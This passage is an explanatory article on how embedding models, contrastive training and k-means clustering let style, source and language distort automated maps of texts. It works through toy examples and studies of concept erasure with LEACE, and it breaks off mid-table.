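# How Text Embeddings Distort Automated Maps of AI Safety Writing and Model Behavior

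## From texts to a map: embeddings, similarity and clusters

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An embedding model, the neural network that produces the list, learns to place related texts close together. Software can then search the points, group them or plot them. A map of a collection of texts is any such grouping or plot. People make these maps when they have more documents than they can read.

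In AI safety, maps and embedding searches have three main uses. AI companies monitor their products by clustering summaries of users' conversations to see what people do with a model and where they misuse it. People who oversee AI systems search large stores of documents with a dense retriever, which ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Reviewers of the research literature use embeddings to find and group papers, and increasingly use language models to write the summary.

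Besides subject matter, a text's style (tone, formality, format), length, language, dialect and source affect where its point lies. Such a property is a confounder when it affects similarity but the analyst wants to measure something else. The resulting pattern is an artifact when a reader mistakes it for a difference in content.

### From tokens to a single point

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". A text of 300 tokens has 300 vectors, and a step called pooling merges them into one. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this design as standard for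 nearly all current embedding models.

The usual way to combine token vectors into one embedding is mean pooling, which averages them: for token vectors x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. The average discards how the vectors are spread around it, so two quite different sets of token vectors could produce the same embedding. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens by scoring the loss from 0 to 1 on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The average score was 0.396 for BERT, an older language model not specially trained for embeddings, and 0.018 for GTE-base, an embedding model built on BERT. Such training improved the scores of most models they tested, but worsened one model's score. Averaging loses less than one might expect, though long texts can still lose some of their variety. Other models use the last token's vector instead.

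To compare two embeddings u and v, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from -1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) explains that most sentence embedding models scale their output to length 1. The cosine is then just the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Every coordinate contributes to the total, so you can't tell from the total alone which ones made it high.

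Embedding models can give high similarity scores to texts that differ in meaning or word order. Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, reports a cosine similarity of 0.988 between "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin", and 0.93 between a sentence about Berlin and the same words in scrambled order. Mean pooling may contribute because an average ignores order, but it isn't needed for a high score. A model from another developer uses the vector of a special first token instead of an average, and it also gave 0.93 for the scrambled sentence. Jina AI attributes the high scores to training.

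### Training on pairs

Embedding models learn by contrastive training. The trainer takes an anchor text x, a partner y⁺ that belongs with it, and a set of texts y₁⁻ to y_N⁻ that do not. The training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = -log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a small number that sharpens differences. When the true partner scores well above the others, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. With one wrong partner and τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.69 if the two partners tie and 0.13 if the true partner leads by only 0.1 in cosine similarity. Over millions of steps, training moves true partners together and the rest apart.

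The trainer usually takes the wrong partners from the other pairs in the same batch, so they don't have to be collected separately. True pairs are also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues list titles with the body of a web page, titles with abstracts, posts with comments, and questions with answers. At OpenAI, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, treated neighboring passages on the internet as pairs. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, gathered 470 million pairs from 29 datasets and kept about half after filtering. This method is still in use. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a broad contrastive stage, then a second stage with deliberately difficult wrong partners, then a third on several tasks at once.

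The loss rewards the network for scoring the true partner higher, whatever features it uses to do so. A title and its article share a subject, but also an author, a house style, a level of formality and jargon. If a batch contains one pair from a law firm's website among recipes and forum posts, the network can identify the partner by its legal prose alone, and training reinforces this.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give this a mathematical form. They prove that, under idealized conditions, contrastive training keeps exactly those properties that both members of a pair always share and discards those that can vary. They name the shared part "content" and the varying part "style", whatever the properties happen to be.

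They also trained a network on computer-drawn images of seven kinds of object, using two small crops of the same image as a pair. The resulting embeddings captured the background color perfectly but predicted the object correctly only 14 percent of the time, which is chance for seven classes. When they also randomly distorted the colors of the crops, the embeddings predicted the object correctly every time and held almost no information about the background. The researchers ran no such test on text, and pairs from the web do not meet the conditions of the proof. Still, text embeddings would probably treat a house style as "content" if a title and its article always share it.

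Engineers know about this problem. Nussbaum and colleagues fill each batch from a single source to discourage what they call "source-specific shortcuts". *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) describes the same precaution, which stops the model from using differences between tasks to spot the wrong partners. *Arctic-Embed* (2024) credits it with a dramatic improvement in quality, which suggests that the shortcut does harm. The fix is only partial, because the model is still rewarded for telling one forum writer from another, even though it is no longer rewarded for telling a forum from a journal.

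Researchers who want to measure style have the opposite problem. They pair texts by the same author and contrast them with texts by different authors. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) points out that if the different authors were writing in unrelated discussions, the model can learn to separate them by topic. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) addresses this problem, and one remedy is to pair texts that one author wrote on different topics. According to *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, most style models differ mainly in how their makers choose the pairs.

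### Four texts, sorted two ways

Clustering sorts points into groups by distance, without predefined labels. In k-means, a common method, the analyst picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimize the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the squared distance from each point to its center, added up over all points.

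An imaginary embedding gives each of four texts two coordinates. The first represents topic, with 1 for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and -1 for export controls on computer chips. The second represents style, with 2 for journal prose and -2 for a chatty blog post. The journal paper and the blog post on interpretability are at (1, 2) and (1, -2). The journal paper and the blog post on export controls are at (-1, 2) and (-1, -2).

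Each point lies √5 from the origin, so every cosine is a dot product divided by 5. The cosine is (1 - 4)/5 = -0.6 for the two interpretability texts and (-1 + 4)/5 = 0.6 for the two journal papers, which have no topic in common. A search for texts similar to the interpretability paper would therefore rank the paper on export controls above the blog post on interpretability.

With k = 2 there are four kinds of split:

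| Split | Within-cluster sum of squares |
|---|---|
| Journal papers / blog posts | 4 |
| One text alone / the other three | 13.3 |
| Interpretability / export controls | 16 |
| Each text with the one that differs from it in both respects | 20 |

If the split follows style, the centers are (0, 2) and (0, -2), each text is at distance 1 from its center, and the squared distances total 4. If it follows topic, the centers are (1, 0) and (-1, 0), each text is at distance 2, and the total is 16. K-means looks for the lowest total, so it splits by style. A run that starts from the two topic centers will stay there, which is one reason to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the lowest total. In general, with topic at ±a and style at ±b, the total is 4a² for the style split and 4b² for the topic split, so k-means splits along whichever has the larger spread.

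The embedding preserves all the information about topic, so a classifier trained on labeled examples could identify the topic from the first coordinate without error. K-means, however, has no labels and groups texts using only the distances between their embeddings.

Plotting the embeddings can make this problem worse. Software has to project real embeddings to two dimensions to draw them. UMAP is a popular method for this, often paired with HDBSCAN for clustering. The equivalent in the toy example is to project from two dimensions to one, keeping the direction in which the points vary most. That direction is the style axis, which accounts for 80 percent of the variance. Both journal papers land on one point and both blog posts on another, so the plot no longer shows any difference in topic.

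Each cluster then needs a short label, which a language model often writes after reading some of the cluster's texts. It might label a cluster of two blog posts, one on interpretability and one on export controls, "Public debate about AI", and the cluster of two papers "Technical and policy research". Both labels sound like topics, so a reader who saw only the labels couldn't tell that both clusters cover interpretability and export controls.

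The example assumes that style has twice the spread of topic, which may not hold for real embeddings. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a benchmark in which they ran k-means on texts with known style labels, such as author or register, and scored the match between clusters and labels from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose model, scored 2.7, while the best style model scored 25.9. This suggests that style seldom dominates the distances, at least for that general-purpose model. But E5-large-v2, an older general-purpose model, scored 11.1, so models differ a good deal. Also, 58 of the benchmark's 96 datasets concern the styles of individual authors, a finer distinction than the one between a journal and a blog.

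*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports another reassuring result, for a small model called F2LLM-v2-80M. In a pool of texts that each existed in many styles, 98.8 percent of the nearest neighbors the model returned were versions of the same original text. Most maps are a harder test, because two texts on one topic have far less in common than two versions of one text. Whether style or topic affects similarity more depends on the model and the collection, so an analyst has to measure it.

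### Topic, claim, stance and intent

Even apart from style, "similar in meaning" is ambiguous, because texts can be similar in *topic*, *claim*, *stance* or *intent*, and grouping them by each would produce a different map. Two articles can share a topic, such as a pause in the training of large AI models, but make opposite claims about whether a pause would reduce or increase risk. Two writers can agree that it would reduce risk but differ in stance, because one of them thinks its drawbacks are too great. And "Sure, a pause will fix everything" is worded as an endorsement, but the writer means it as mockery.

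*C-STS* (2023), which introduced a test of similarity in a stated respect, writes overall similarity as a weighted sum, w₁·sim₁ + w₂·sim₂ + …, with one term for each aspect and weights that add up to 1. People who rate sentence pairs for similarity each choose their own weights and never state them. An embedding model also has something like weights, which it learns from its training pairs. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) separates the question "similar in what respect?" from "similar after removing what?" An analyst who wants to remove a confounder from the embeddings faces the second question.

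Whether a pattern is an artifact therefore depends on the question being asked. The style split in the four-text example would be useful to someone studying how journals and blogs differ in their treatment of AI. For a funder who wants to know which subjects get attention, the same split is an artifact.

The tasks used to train embedding models can require different texts to be close together. Nussbaum and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of France?", which should be closest to a rewording of the question in a similarity task but to the sentence that answers it in a search task. They therefore add a short prefix naming the task to every text. Neelakantan and colleagues found that with longer training, their models got better at search and classification but worse at judging whether sentences are similar. They speculate that this is because a sentence and its negation can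 both be relevant to a search without being "similar".

The main experiment in Adeola gives the most direct evidence on how embeddings handle claims. Each of its 8,327 test cases has an original passage, a near-copy with one fact changed (a magnesium surface becomes a beryllium surface), and a faithful rewrite in other words. The embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 percent of cases. Length accounts for part of this, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. But even in the quarter of cases with the least padding, the near-copy's cosine similarity to the original was higher by 0.12 on average. After retraining on triplets of the same kind, the model placed the faithful rewrite closer in 29 percent of cases, but its embeddings became much less useful for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The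 original behavior is fine for a map of topics, where papers on magnesium and beryllium surfaces belong side by side, but it would be a serious fault in a map of who asserts what.

Stance and intent are harder for embeddings to capture. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets about implied meaning, stance, and social or political slant. A baseline that only counts words averaged 62.2 percent accuracy, and the embedding models averaged between 64.8 and 75.2. Sun and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for the weaker models, one of which did slightly worse than the baseline on stance (72.9 percent against 73.4). But it understates the gains of the best models. On political bias, the top model reached 71.5 percent, compared with 41.6 for the baseline. These results show that an embedding holds some information about stance,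 but k-means would sort texts by stance only if differences in stance outweighed differences in topic, as differences in style did in the four-text example.

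## Political documents that cluster by source

A U.S. senator's tweet about immigration and the official summary of an immigration bill have little in common besides their topic. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) pooled 5,000 senators' tweets with 5,000 summaries of congressional bills, embedded them and sorted them into 25 clusters with k-means. Some clusters were mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries. After the researchers removed source information from the embeddings and clustered them again, the new clusters mixed the two sources more evenly and still grouped documents by subject.

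The tweets and bills have no topic labels, so nobody can score how well either set of clusters matches the topics. To compute such scores, Fan and colleagues used other collections, in which people had already labeled the topics or matched documents about the same event.

### What goes into a similarity score

Fan and colleagues model an embedding X as a sum:

X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + noise

Z is the content the analyst cares about, such as topic. C stands for recorded confounders, such as source or language, and U for unrecorded ones. Each matrix B turns a property into a position in the embedding space. Under the model's assumptions, Z, C and U each average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

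The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their embeddings, x₀ and x₁. If Γ_jk stands for B_jᵀB_k, which measures how far the directions for two properties overlap, then multiplying out gives nine terms, plus some that involve noise:

x₀ᵀx₁ = z₀ᵀΓ_zz z₁ + c₀ᵀΓ_cc c₁ + u₀ᵀΓ_uu u₁ + z₀ᵀΓ_zc c₁ + c₀ᵀΓ_cz z₁ + z₀ᵀΓ_zu u₁ + u₀ᵀΓ_uz z₁ + c₀ᵀΓ_cu u₁ + u₀ᵀΓ_uc c₁ + …

Only the first term compares content with content, while the second compares sources. When there are two sources of equal size, the second term is positive for documents from the same source and negative otherwise. The terms that mix z and c matter when a source and a topic point in similar directions. For instance, if legal prose lay close to the topic of crime, every bill would look somewhat more like a document about crime.

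In the four-text example, the topic term is 1 or -1 and the style term is 4 or -4, so the two journal papers came out more alike than the two texts on interpretability. The mixed terms are zero because the two axes are perpendicular.

### Removing the source, step by step

Concept erasure means editing embeddings so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. Fan and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method needs a label for every text, such as "tweet" or "bill".

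Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent. No linear classifier, meaning one that just adds up weighted coordinates, can predict the label better than a constant guess. Every group of texts has the same average embedding. And every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the label. To block all linear classifiers, it is therefore enough to make the group averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by mean squared distance:

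r(x) = x - W⁺PW(x - μ)

Here μ is the average embedding, W is a rescaling called whitening, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the directions that vary with the label. In the four-text example, with the label 1 for journals and -1 for blogs, the calculation goes like this:

1. **Covariance.** The topic coordinate has covariance 0 with the label, because each source has one text on each topic. The style coordinate has covariance 2. The result is the vector (0, 2).
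2. **Whitening.** This step rescales the points so that they vary equally in every direction. Topic has variance 1 and style has variance 4, so whitening halves the style coordinate. The texts move to (±1, ±1) and the covariance vector becomes (0, 1).
3. **Projection.** LEACE removes the part of each point that lies along the covariance vector, which leaves (±1, 0).
4. **Unwhitening.** Reversing the rescaling doubles the style coordinate, which is now zero, so the points stay where they are.

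Both interpretability texts end up at (1, 0) and both export-control texts at (-1, 0). The cosine similarity is now 1 between texts on the same topic and -1 between texts on different topics. The within-cluster sum of squares falls from 16 to 0 for the split by topic and stays at 4 for the split by source, so k-means now sorts by topic.

Whitening made no difference in this example because topic and style vary independently. The coordinates of real embeddings vary together, and whitening then keeps the edit as small as possible. LEACE also removes only one direction when there are two sources, and at most two when there are three, out of the 384 to 1,024 dimensions in the models that Fan and colleagues tested.

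### Ten models, before and after

The first labeled collection came from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts policy documents from many sources into one set of topics. It had 3,211 bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles with 21 topic labels, such as education. Fan and colleagues grouped the embeddings into 21 clusters and compared them with the labels using two measures. *Purity* is the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how much two groupings agree about which pairs of texts belong together, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

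The other collections contained pairs of documents. Some pairs were summaries of the same U.S. Supreme Court case from two different sources, drawn from Wikipedia and the legal information services LexisNexis and Oyez. Others were summaries of the same Swiss court decision in two languages, or news articles about similar events, one in English and one in another language. The researchers used each document as a query and searched the pooled collection for its partner. *Recall@1* is the share of queries for which the partner ranked first, and *Recall@10* is the share for which it ranked in the top ten.

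They ran these tests on ten embedding models, with between 23 million and 560 million parameters. A selection of the results shows how much the effect varies:

| Documents | Property erased | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, orders and newspapers | Source | MPNet | Purity | 0.334 | 0.481 |
| Bills, orders and newspapers | Source | MPNet | Adjusted Rand index | 0.130 | 0.259 |
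| Orders and newspapers | Source | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Supreme Court cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | E5-base | Recall@1 | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | Source | MPNet | Recall@1 | 0.724 | 0.775 |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | Recall@1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | MiniLM | Recall@1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

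Erasure raised purity for all ten models on every combination of political sources, though sometimes by almost nothing. Source was clearly distorting the clusters, but it wasn't the only problem. Even after erasure, more than half of the political documents embedded with MPNet were in a cluster whose main topic differed from their own.

The searches improved more. Before erasure, E5-large ranked the matching summary first in about 18% of searches from German to Italian and vice versa. Afterward it did so in about 83%, the largest gain among the ten models on that language pair. Nomic-v2, a newer multilingual model, rose from 60.0% to 76.5%. MiniLM, which is not multilingual, stayed close to zero. Erasing language can only uncover matches in content that the embedding already holds.

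Gains were smaller where the sources were already similar. For example, LexisNexis and Oyez both publish technical summaries based on the court's opinion, and French and Italian are closer to each other than either is to German. Fan and colleagues also found that Recall@1 improved by a larger percentage in collections where a single direction accounted for more of the variance (correlation 0.79). For the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost exactly. A two-dimensional plot that keeps the directions of greatest variance would therefore show the split between languages but little about the law.

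*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with E5-small on six collections. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent replication. The results agree closely with that paper's. On the political documents, purity rose from 0.242 to 0.352. With Swiss summaries in three languages pooled, Recall@10 rose from 0.492 to 0.969.

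To check whether erasure damages the embeddings for other uses, Fan and colleagues took erasers they had fitted to the political and Supreme Court documents and applied them to 16 standard tests of legal search, news search and sentence similarity. No score fell by more than 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse the edited embeddings. It is weaker evidence that erasure preserves topic information in the pooled collection itself, because the benchmark texts come from elsewhere and may hardly vary along the one direction that the eraser deletes. Kiepura and colleagues also found small effects on unfamiliar tests when an edit removed few directions, but larger losses in legal search when it removed many.

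In the first paper, a cruder method did much worse. Fan and colleagues deleted the direction of greatest variance without using any labels, and one legal search score fell from 0.864 to 0.012. That drop is hard to explain given the later finding about small edits, and it may come from how they carried out the deletion.

### Why sources end up apart

Fan and colleagues attribute the separation to training, particularly to the single-source batches that Nussbaum and colleagues and other developers use. In such a batch, all the candidates share the anchor's source. If the embedding has a direction for source, that direction adds the same amount to every similarity in the batch, and the amount cancels out of the loss. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove the direction. Training on pairs from different sources, such as a tweet and the bill it discusses, would penalize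 the difference, but such pairs can be scarce. Fan and colleagues describe a similar problem in multilingual models, where training on translations brings languages closer together but training on large amounts of single-language text moves them apart.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One way to do so would be to train the same model once with single-source batches and once with mixed ones, then measure how far apart the sources lie. Mixed batches might well push the sources further apart, because they let the model use source as a shortcut.

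Published comparisons of single-source and mixed batches measure search quality instead. In *Arctic-Embed*, a run with single-source batches outperformed a mixed run that used four times as much data and computing power. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, split a single dataset into batches by topic, which improved search on that dataset by about 2 percent. He suggests that the model learns more from wrong partners on the same topic because they are harder to rule out, but says he has no conclusive theory. Given gains like these, developers are unlikely to give up single-source batches to improve maps.

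Batches can't be the whole cause of clustering by language. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings taken directly from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with no contrastive training, already clustered by language. In 36.2 percent of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, found the same signal with a linear classifier. It identified which of 16 languages a text was in with 96 to 98 percent accuracy for most of the models they tested, including three not trained for search. The exception was LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, where accuracy was 81.6 percent. This supports part of Fan and colleagues' account, that pairs which cross the divide reduce the separation. Whether the same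 holds for sources within one language remains untested.

### What erasure needs and what it leaves behind

LEACE can remove only a confounder that the analyst has thought of and labeled. Source is easy to label, because someone who pools forum posts with papers on AI alignment knows where each text came from. Tone, or an unreported change in data collection, is harder to label, and these unrecorded confounders stay in the embedding as U. Labels can also be too fine-grained. Erasing the outlet did not improve the search on pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each.

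Kiepura and colleagues tried to erase source information without labels. They ran k-means on the embeddings and used the resulting clusters in place of source labels. On the Swiss summaries, this worked exactly as well as using the true languages, because the clusters matched the languages. It worked poorly for Supreme Court summaries embedded with MiniLM, whose clusters barely matched the sources (an adjusted Rand index of 0.08). If the clusters follow topic instead, the method will erase topic, and an analyst without labels has no sure way to tell.

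LEACE also removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. Suppose journal papers lie close to the center of the space and blog posts lie scattered around it in every direction. The two averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that uses distance from the center can still tell them apart. Kiepura and colleagues measured how much of this information remains, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. After LEACE had erased language from the Swiss summaries, a linear classifier scored 0.577 on new texts and a small neural network scored 0.923. For source in the Supreme Court summaries, the scores were 0.615 and 0.880. The searches still improved a great deal, so the leftover information may do little harm to a map, though Kiepura and colleagues leave that question open.

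Huang and colleagues got more mixed results using LEACE as a baseline for search across languages. On questions and answers in 11 languages, it raised the score of the model mDPR from 31.7 to 38.7 out of 100 but lowered LaBSE's from 64.0 to 62.0. LaBSE had the weakest language signal, so erasing that signal could help less. Fan and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that erasure may help less in matching a short query to a document than in matching two documents.

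The most serious limit for a mapmaker appears when source and topic go together. Suppose a collection has eight texts with the same coordinates as in the four-text example. Three of the four journal papers are about interpretability and one is about export controls, while for the four blog posts it is the other way round. The covariance with the source label is now (0.5, 2), because journal papers lean toward interpretability, and LEACE moves each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ - x₂/4, 0):

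| Texts | Number | Topic coordinate before | Topic coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, journal | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interpretability, blog | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Export controls, journal | 1 | -1 | -1.5 |
| Export controls, blog | 3 | -1 | -0.5 |

Journals and blogs both average 0 after the edit, as LEACE guarantees. But the edit also shrinks the gap between the two topics' average positions on the topic axis from 2 to 1.5. Source is still visible within each topic, since the blog post on interpretability lies one unit away from the papers on interpretability. If every journal paper were about interpretability and every blog post about export controls, LEACE would move all eight texts to the same point.

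He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When a binary attribute is associated with a binary task label, an edit that hides the attribute across the whole collection must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among items with the same task label. Their experiments used images of faces and chest X-rays rather than text. In all four models they tested on faces, the attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label after LEACE.

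They propose a variant that removes the differences between attribute groups within each task group. In the eight-text example, it would move all the texts on each topic to a single point and keep the two topics apart. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes an eraser that preserves the embedding's covariance with a chosen label. Both methods need topic labels, and people usually cluster texts because they don't have those labels.

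The court summaries in Fan and colleagues largely avoid this problem because both sources cover the same cases. The political documents are a harder test, since newspapers and executive orders probably cover different topics. Erasure improved agreement with the topic labels there too, so the benefit of removing the source signal outweighed any loss of topic information.

Other researchers still pool sources and read the clusters as differences in content. In *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, Sudhoff, Perumal and colleagues (2026) clustered 36,206 climate-related texts, a mix of paid advertisements on Meta's platforms and posts on the social network Bluesky. They used MiniLM, one of the ten models that Fan and colleagues studied. Of the 354 themes they found, 257 drew at least 70 percent of their texts from one platform. Sudhoff and colleagues conclude that advertisers promote specific solutions,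 such as solar panels, while the public criticizes corporations and politicians.

That may well be true, and the theme labels describe different subjects. But the researchers also measured the language on the two platforms and found the advertisements more formal, authoritative and positive in tone, so some of the 257 themes could be one-sided because of writing style rather than subject. Using LEACE to erase platform information from the embeddings and then clustering again would give a second estimate of how many themes the platforms share. That estimate could be too high, because advertisers and the public probably do write about different things, and LEACE would remove part of that difference along with the tone.

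## The same story in different styles

Comparing a climate advertisement with a social media post can't show how far style alone moves an embedding, because the two also differ in source and usually in subject. Isolating the effect of style requires the same content in many styles. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947) tells one anecdote, a brief quarrel between bus passengers, in 99 ways. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* is nearly the opposite, a collection of very short news items on crime, politics and many other subjects, all in one ironic voice.

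### One bus ride, 73 styles

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, took 73 texts from each book and used the language model GPT-4o to produce the two missing combinations of topic and style. GPT-4o rewrote Queneau's versions in Fénéon's style, and each of Fénéon's items in the style of a different Queneau version. The result was four groups of 73 texts:

| | One style | Many styles |
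|---|---|---|
| **One topic** | Queneau, rewritten | Queneau, original |
| **Many topics** | Fénéon, original | Fénéon, rewritten |

They did this in French and, starting from published translations, in English. They then embedded all 584 texts with twelve models.

As a first check, they ran k-means with k = 4 and compared the clusters with the four groups. They scored the match by averaging purity and normalized mutual information, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a text's cluster predicts its group. A clustering that separated the bus stories perfectly from the news items but ignored style would score about 0.5. In two-dimensional projections, eleven of the twelve models exceeded that score in each language, with top scores of 0.85 in French and 0.78 in English. On the full embeddings, ten models exceeded it, with top scores of 0.67 in French and 0.75 in English.

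Most models therefore picked up something besides topic, but it may not have been literary style. GPT-4o wrote both rewritten groups, so the clusters could partly reflect machine authorship. The groups also differ in length, because the English prompt for the Fénéon-style rewrites set a limit of fewer than 30 words.

The main test concerned spread. Icard and colleagues projected the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, measured each text's distance from the center of its group, and averaged over 30 runs. If style moves embeddings, a group with many styles should spread out more than a group with one. The table counts the models, out of twelve, that went in the predicted direction:

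| Prediction | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Many topics spread more than one topic (both in many styles) | 11 | 12 |
| Many topics spread more than one topic (both in one style) | 12 | 11 |
| Many styles spread more than one style (both on many topics) | 12 | 12 |
| Many styles spread more than one style (both on the bus story) | 8 | 5 |
| Many topics in one style spread more than one topic in many styles | 9 | 11 |

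In the last row, which compares the two original books, topic had the larger effect in 20 of 24 cases. Three of the four exceptions came from XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBERT, language models that were not trained to produce embeddings.

In the bus-story row, which is the purest test of style, the prediction failed for seven English models, six of them significantly. Icard and colleagues suggest that translation weakened some of the stylistic features. The 30-word limit is another possible cause. GPT-4o had to leave out details to meet it, and if it left out different ones each time, the "one style" group also varied in content. The French prompt set no limit, and the French results fit the prediction better.

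The measure is also unreliable. UMAP adjusts for how densely points lie in each region, so the size of a group in its output is a poor guide to the group's size in the original space. Icard and colleagues focused on two dimensions because those results fit their predictions best. They describe the results in five and ten dimensions as weaker but consistent.

### Imitations of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar

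A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), used 96 versions by Stéphane Tufféry of another bus journey, and 96 passages each from Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. Three language models, from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, each rewrote every Tufféry text in the style of each novelist, producing 864 imitations about the same bus journey. The researchers embedded all the texts with thirteen embedding models.

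In a plot of one model's embeddings, the three novelists' own passages were well separated, but those passages also differ in subject. The imitations, which share a subject, overlapped heavily. The imitations of Céline, who writes in a spoken register, stood out most. Style still affected the embeddings slightly when the topic was fixed.

The researchers then correlated differences in spread with differences in stylistic features such as sentence length and vocabulary. Most of the significant correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. The strongest correlation, 0.21 for Yourcenar's own prose, was with the density of named people, places and organizations, which is arguably a feature of content rather than style. For that reason, Rivera Soto and colleagues exclude counts of named entities from their benchmark's tests of linguistic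 features.

The effect may be weak partly because the imitations were poor. A classifier that used only short strings of characters identified the right novelist for 97 percent of original passages not in its training data, but for only 66 percent of the imitations.

The study's clustering scores are harder to use. It reports an average purity of 0.66 for three clusters compared with three groups of texts: Tufféry's versions, the novelists' passages and the imitations. But the imitations make up 69 percent of the collection, and purity as usually defined can't be lower than the largest group's share, so the researchers must have calculated something else.

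### Training a layer to find style

Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, tested how easily style can be extracted from an existing embedding model. They kept the model fixed and trained small linear layers on top of it, each on a different dataset. Fifteen of the 21 datasets are about meaning. In those, people had rated how similar two sentences were or marked whether one paraphrased the other.

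The other six are about style or emotion. Most consist of triplets: an anchor sentence, a sentence in the same style about something else, and a sentence with the anchor's content in a different style. The score is the share of triplets in which the anchor is closer to the sentence in the same style.

The similarity scores from layers trained on meaning correlated above 0.9 for every pair of datasets, even though some datasets contain image captions and others contain questions from a software forum. On style, a layer generally did poorly on any dataset other than the one Yamauchi and Aizawa had trained it on. They conclude that the original embedding space "primarily encodes semantic information".

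Even training on the right dataset didn't always help. On the model's final output, a trained layer scored 0.83 for toxic versus polite wording but only 0.01 for subjective versus neutral wording, meaning that the sentence with the same content was closer 99 percent of the time. Toxicity was easier to extract halfway through the network, where the score reached 0.92, but maps normally use the final output.

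Yamauchi and Aizawa offer another possible reason for the high correlations. Embeddings often cluster in a narrow region of embedding space, which could lead every layer to learn nearly the same weights regardless of the dataset. If so, the agreement among the layers is weaker evidence that the datasets share one notion of meaning. Yamauchi and Aizawa also tested only two embedding models, both on English text.

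### Present but outweighed

The French experiments found that style affects embeddings, while Yamauchi and Aizawa found that style is hard to extract from them. These results are compatible because an embedding can reflect style without style determining which texts are closest.

Two tests of style show the difference. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) introduced STEL, in which a model gets two sentences in different styles and has to match each with one of two further sentences in those styles. In a harder version, STEL-or-Content, the model has to choose a sentence in the same style as an anchor sentence over a paraphrase of the anchor in another style. In *STYLEDISTANCE*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on RoBERTa-base, a plain language model, which scored 0.90 on STEL and 0.05 on STEL-or-Content.

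The four-text example from the first section can reproduce this pattern if style is weaker than topic. Suppose topic stays at 1 or -1 but style shrinks to 0.5 for journal prose and -0.5 for a blog. The cosine similarities to the interpretability paper, at (1, 0.5), are then:

| Text | Position | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, blog | (1, -0.5) | 0.6 |
| Export controls, journal | (-1, 0.5) | -0.6 |
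| Export controls, blog | (-1, -0.5) | -1 |

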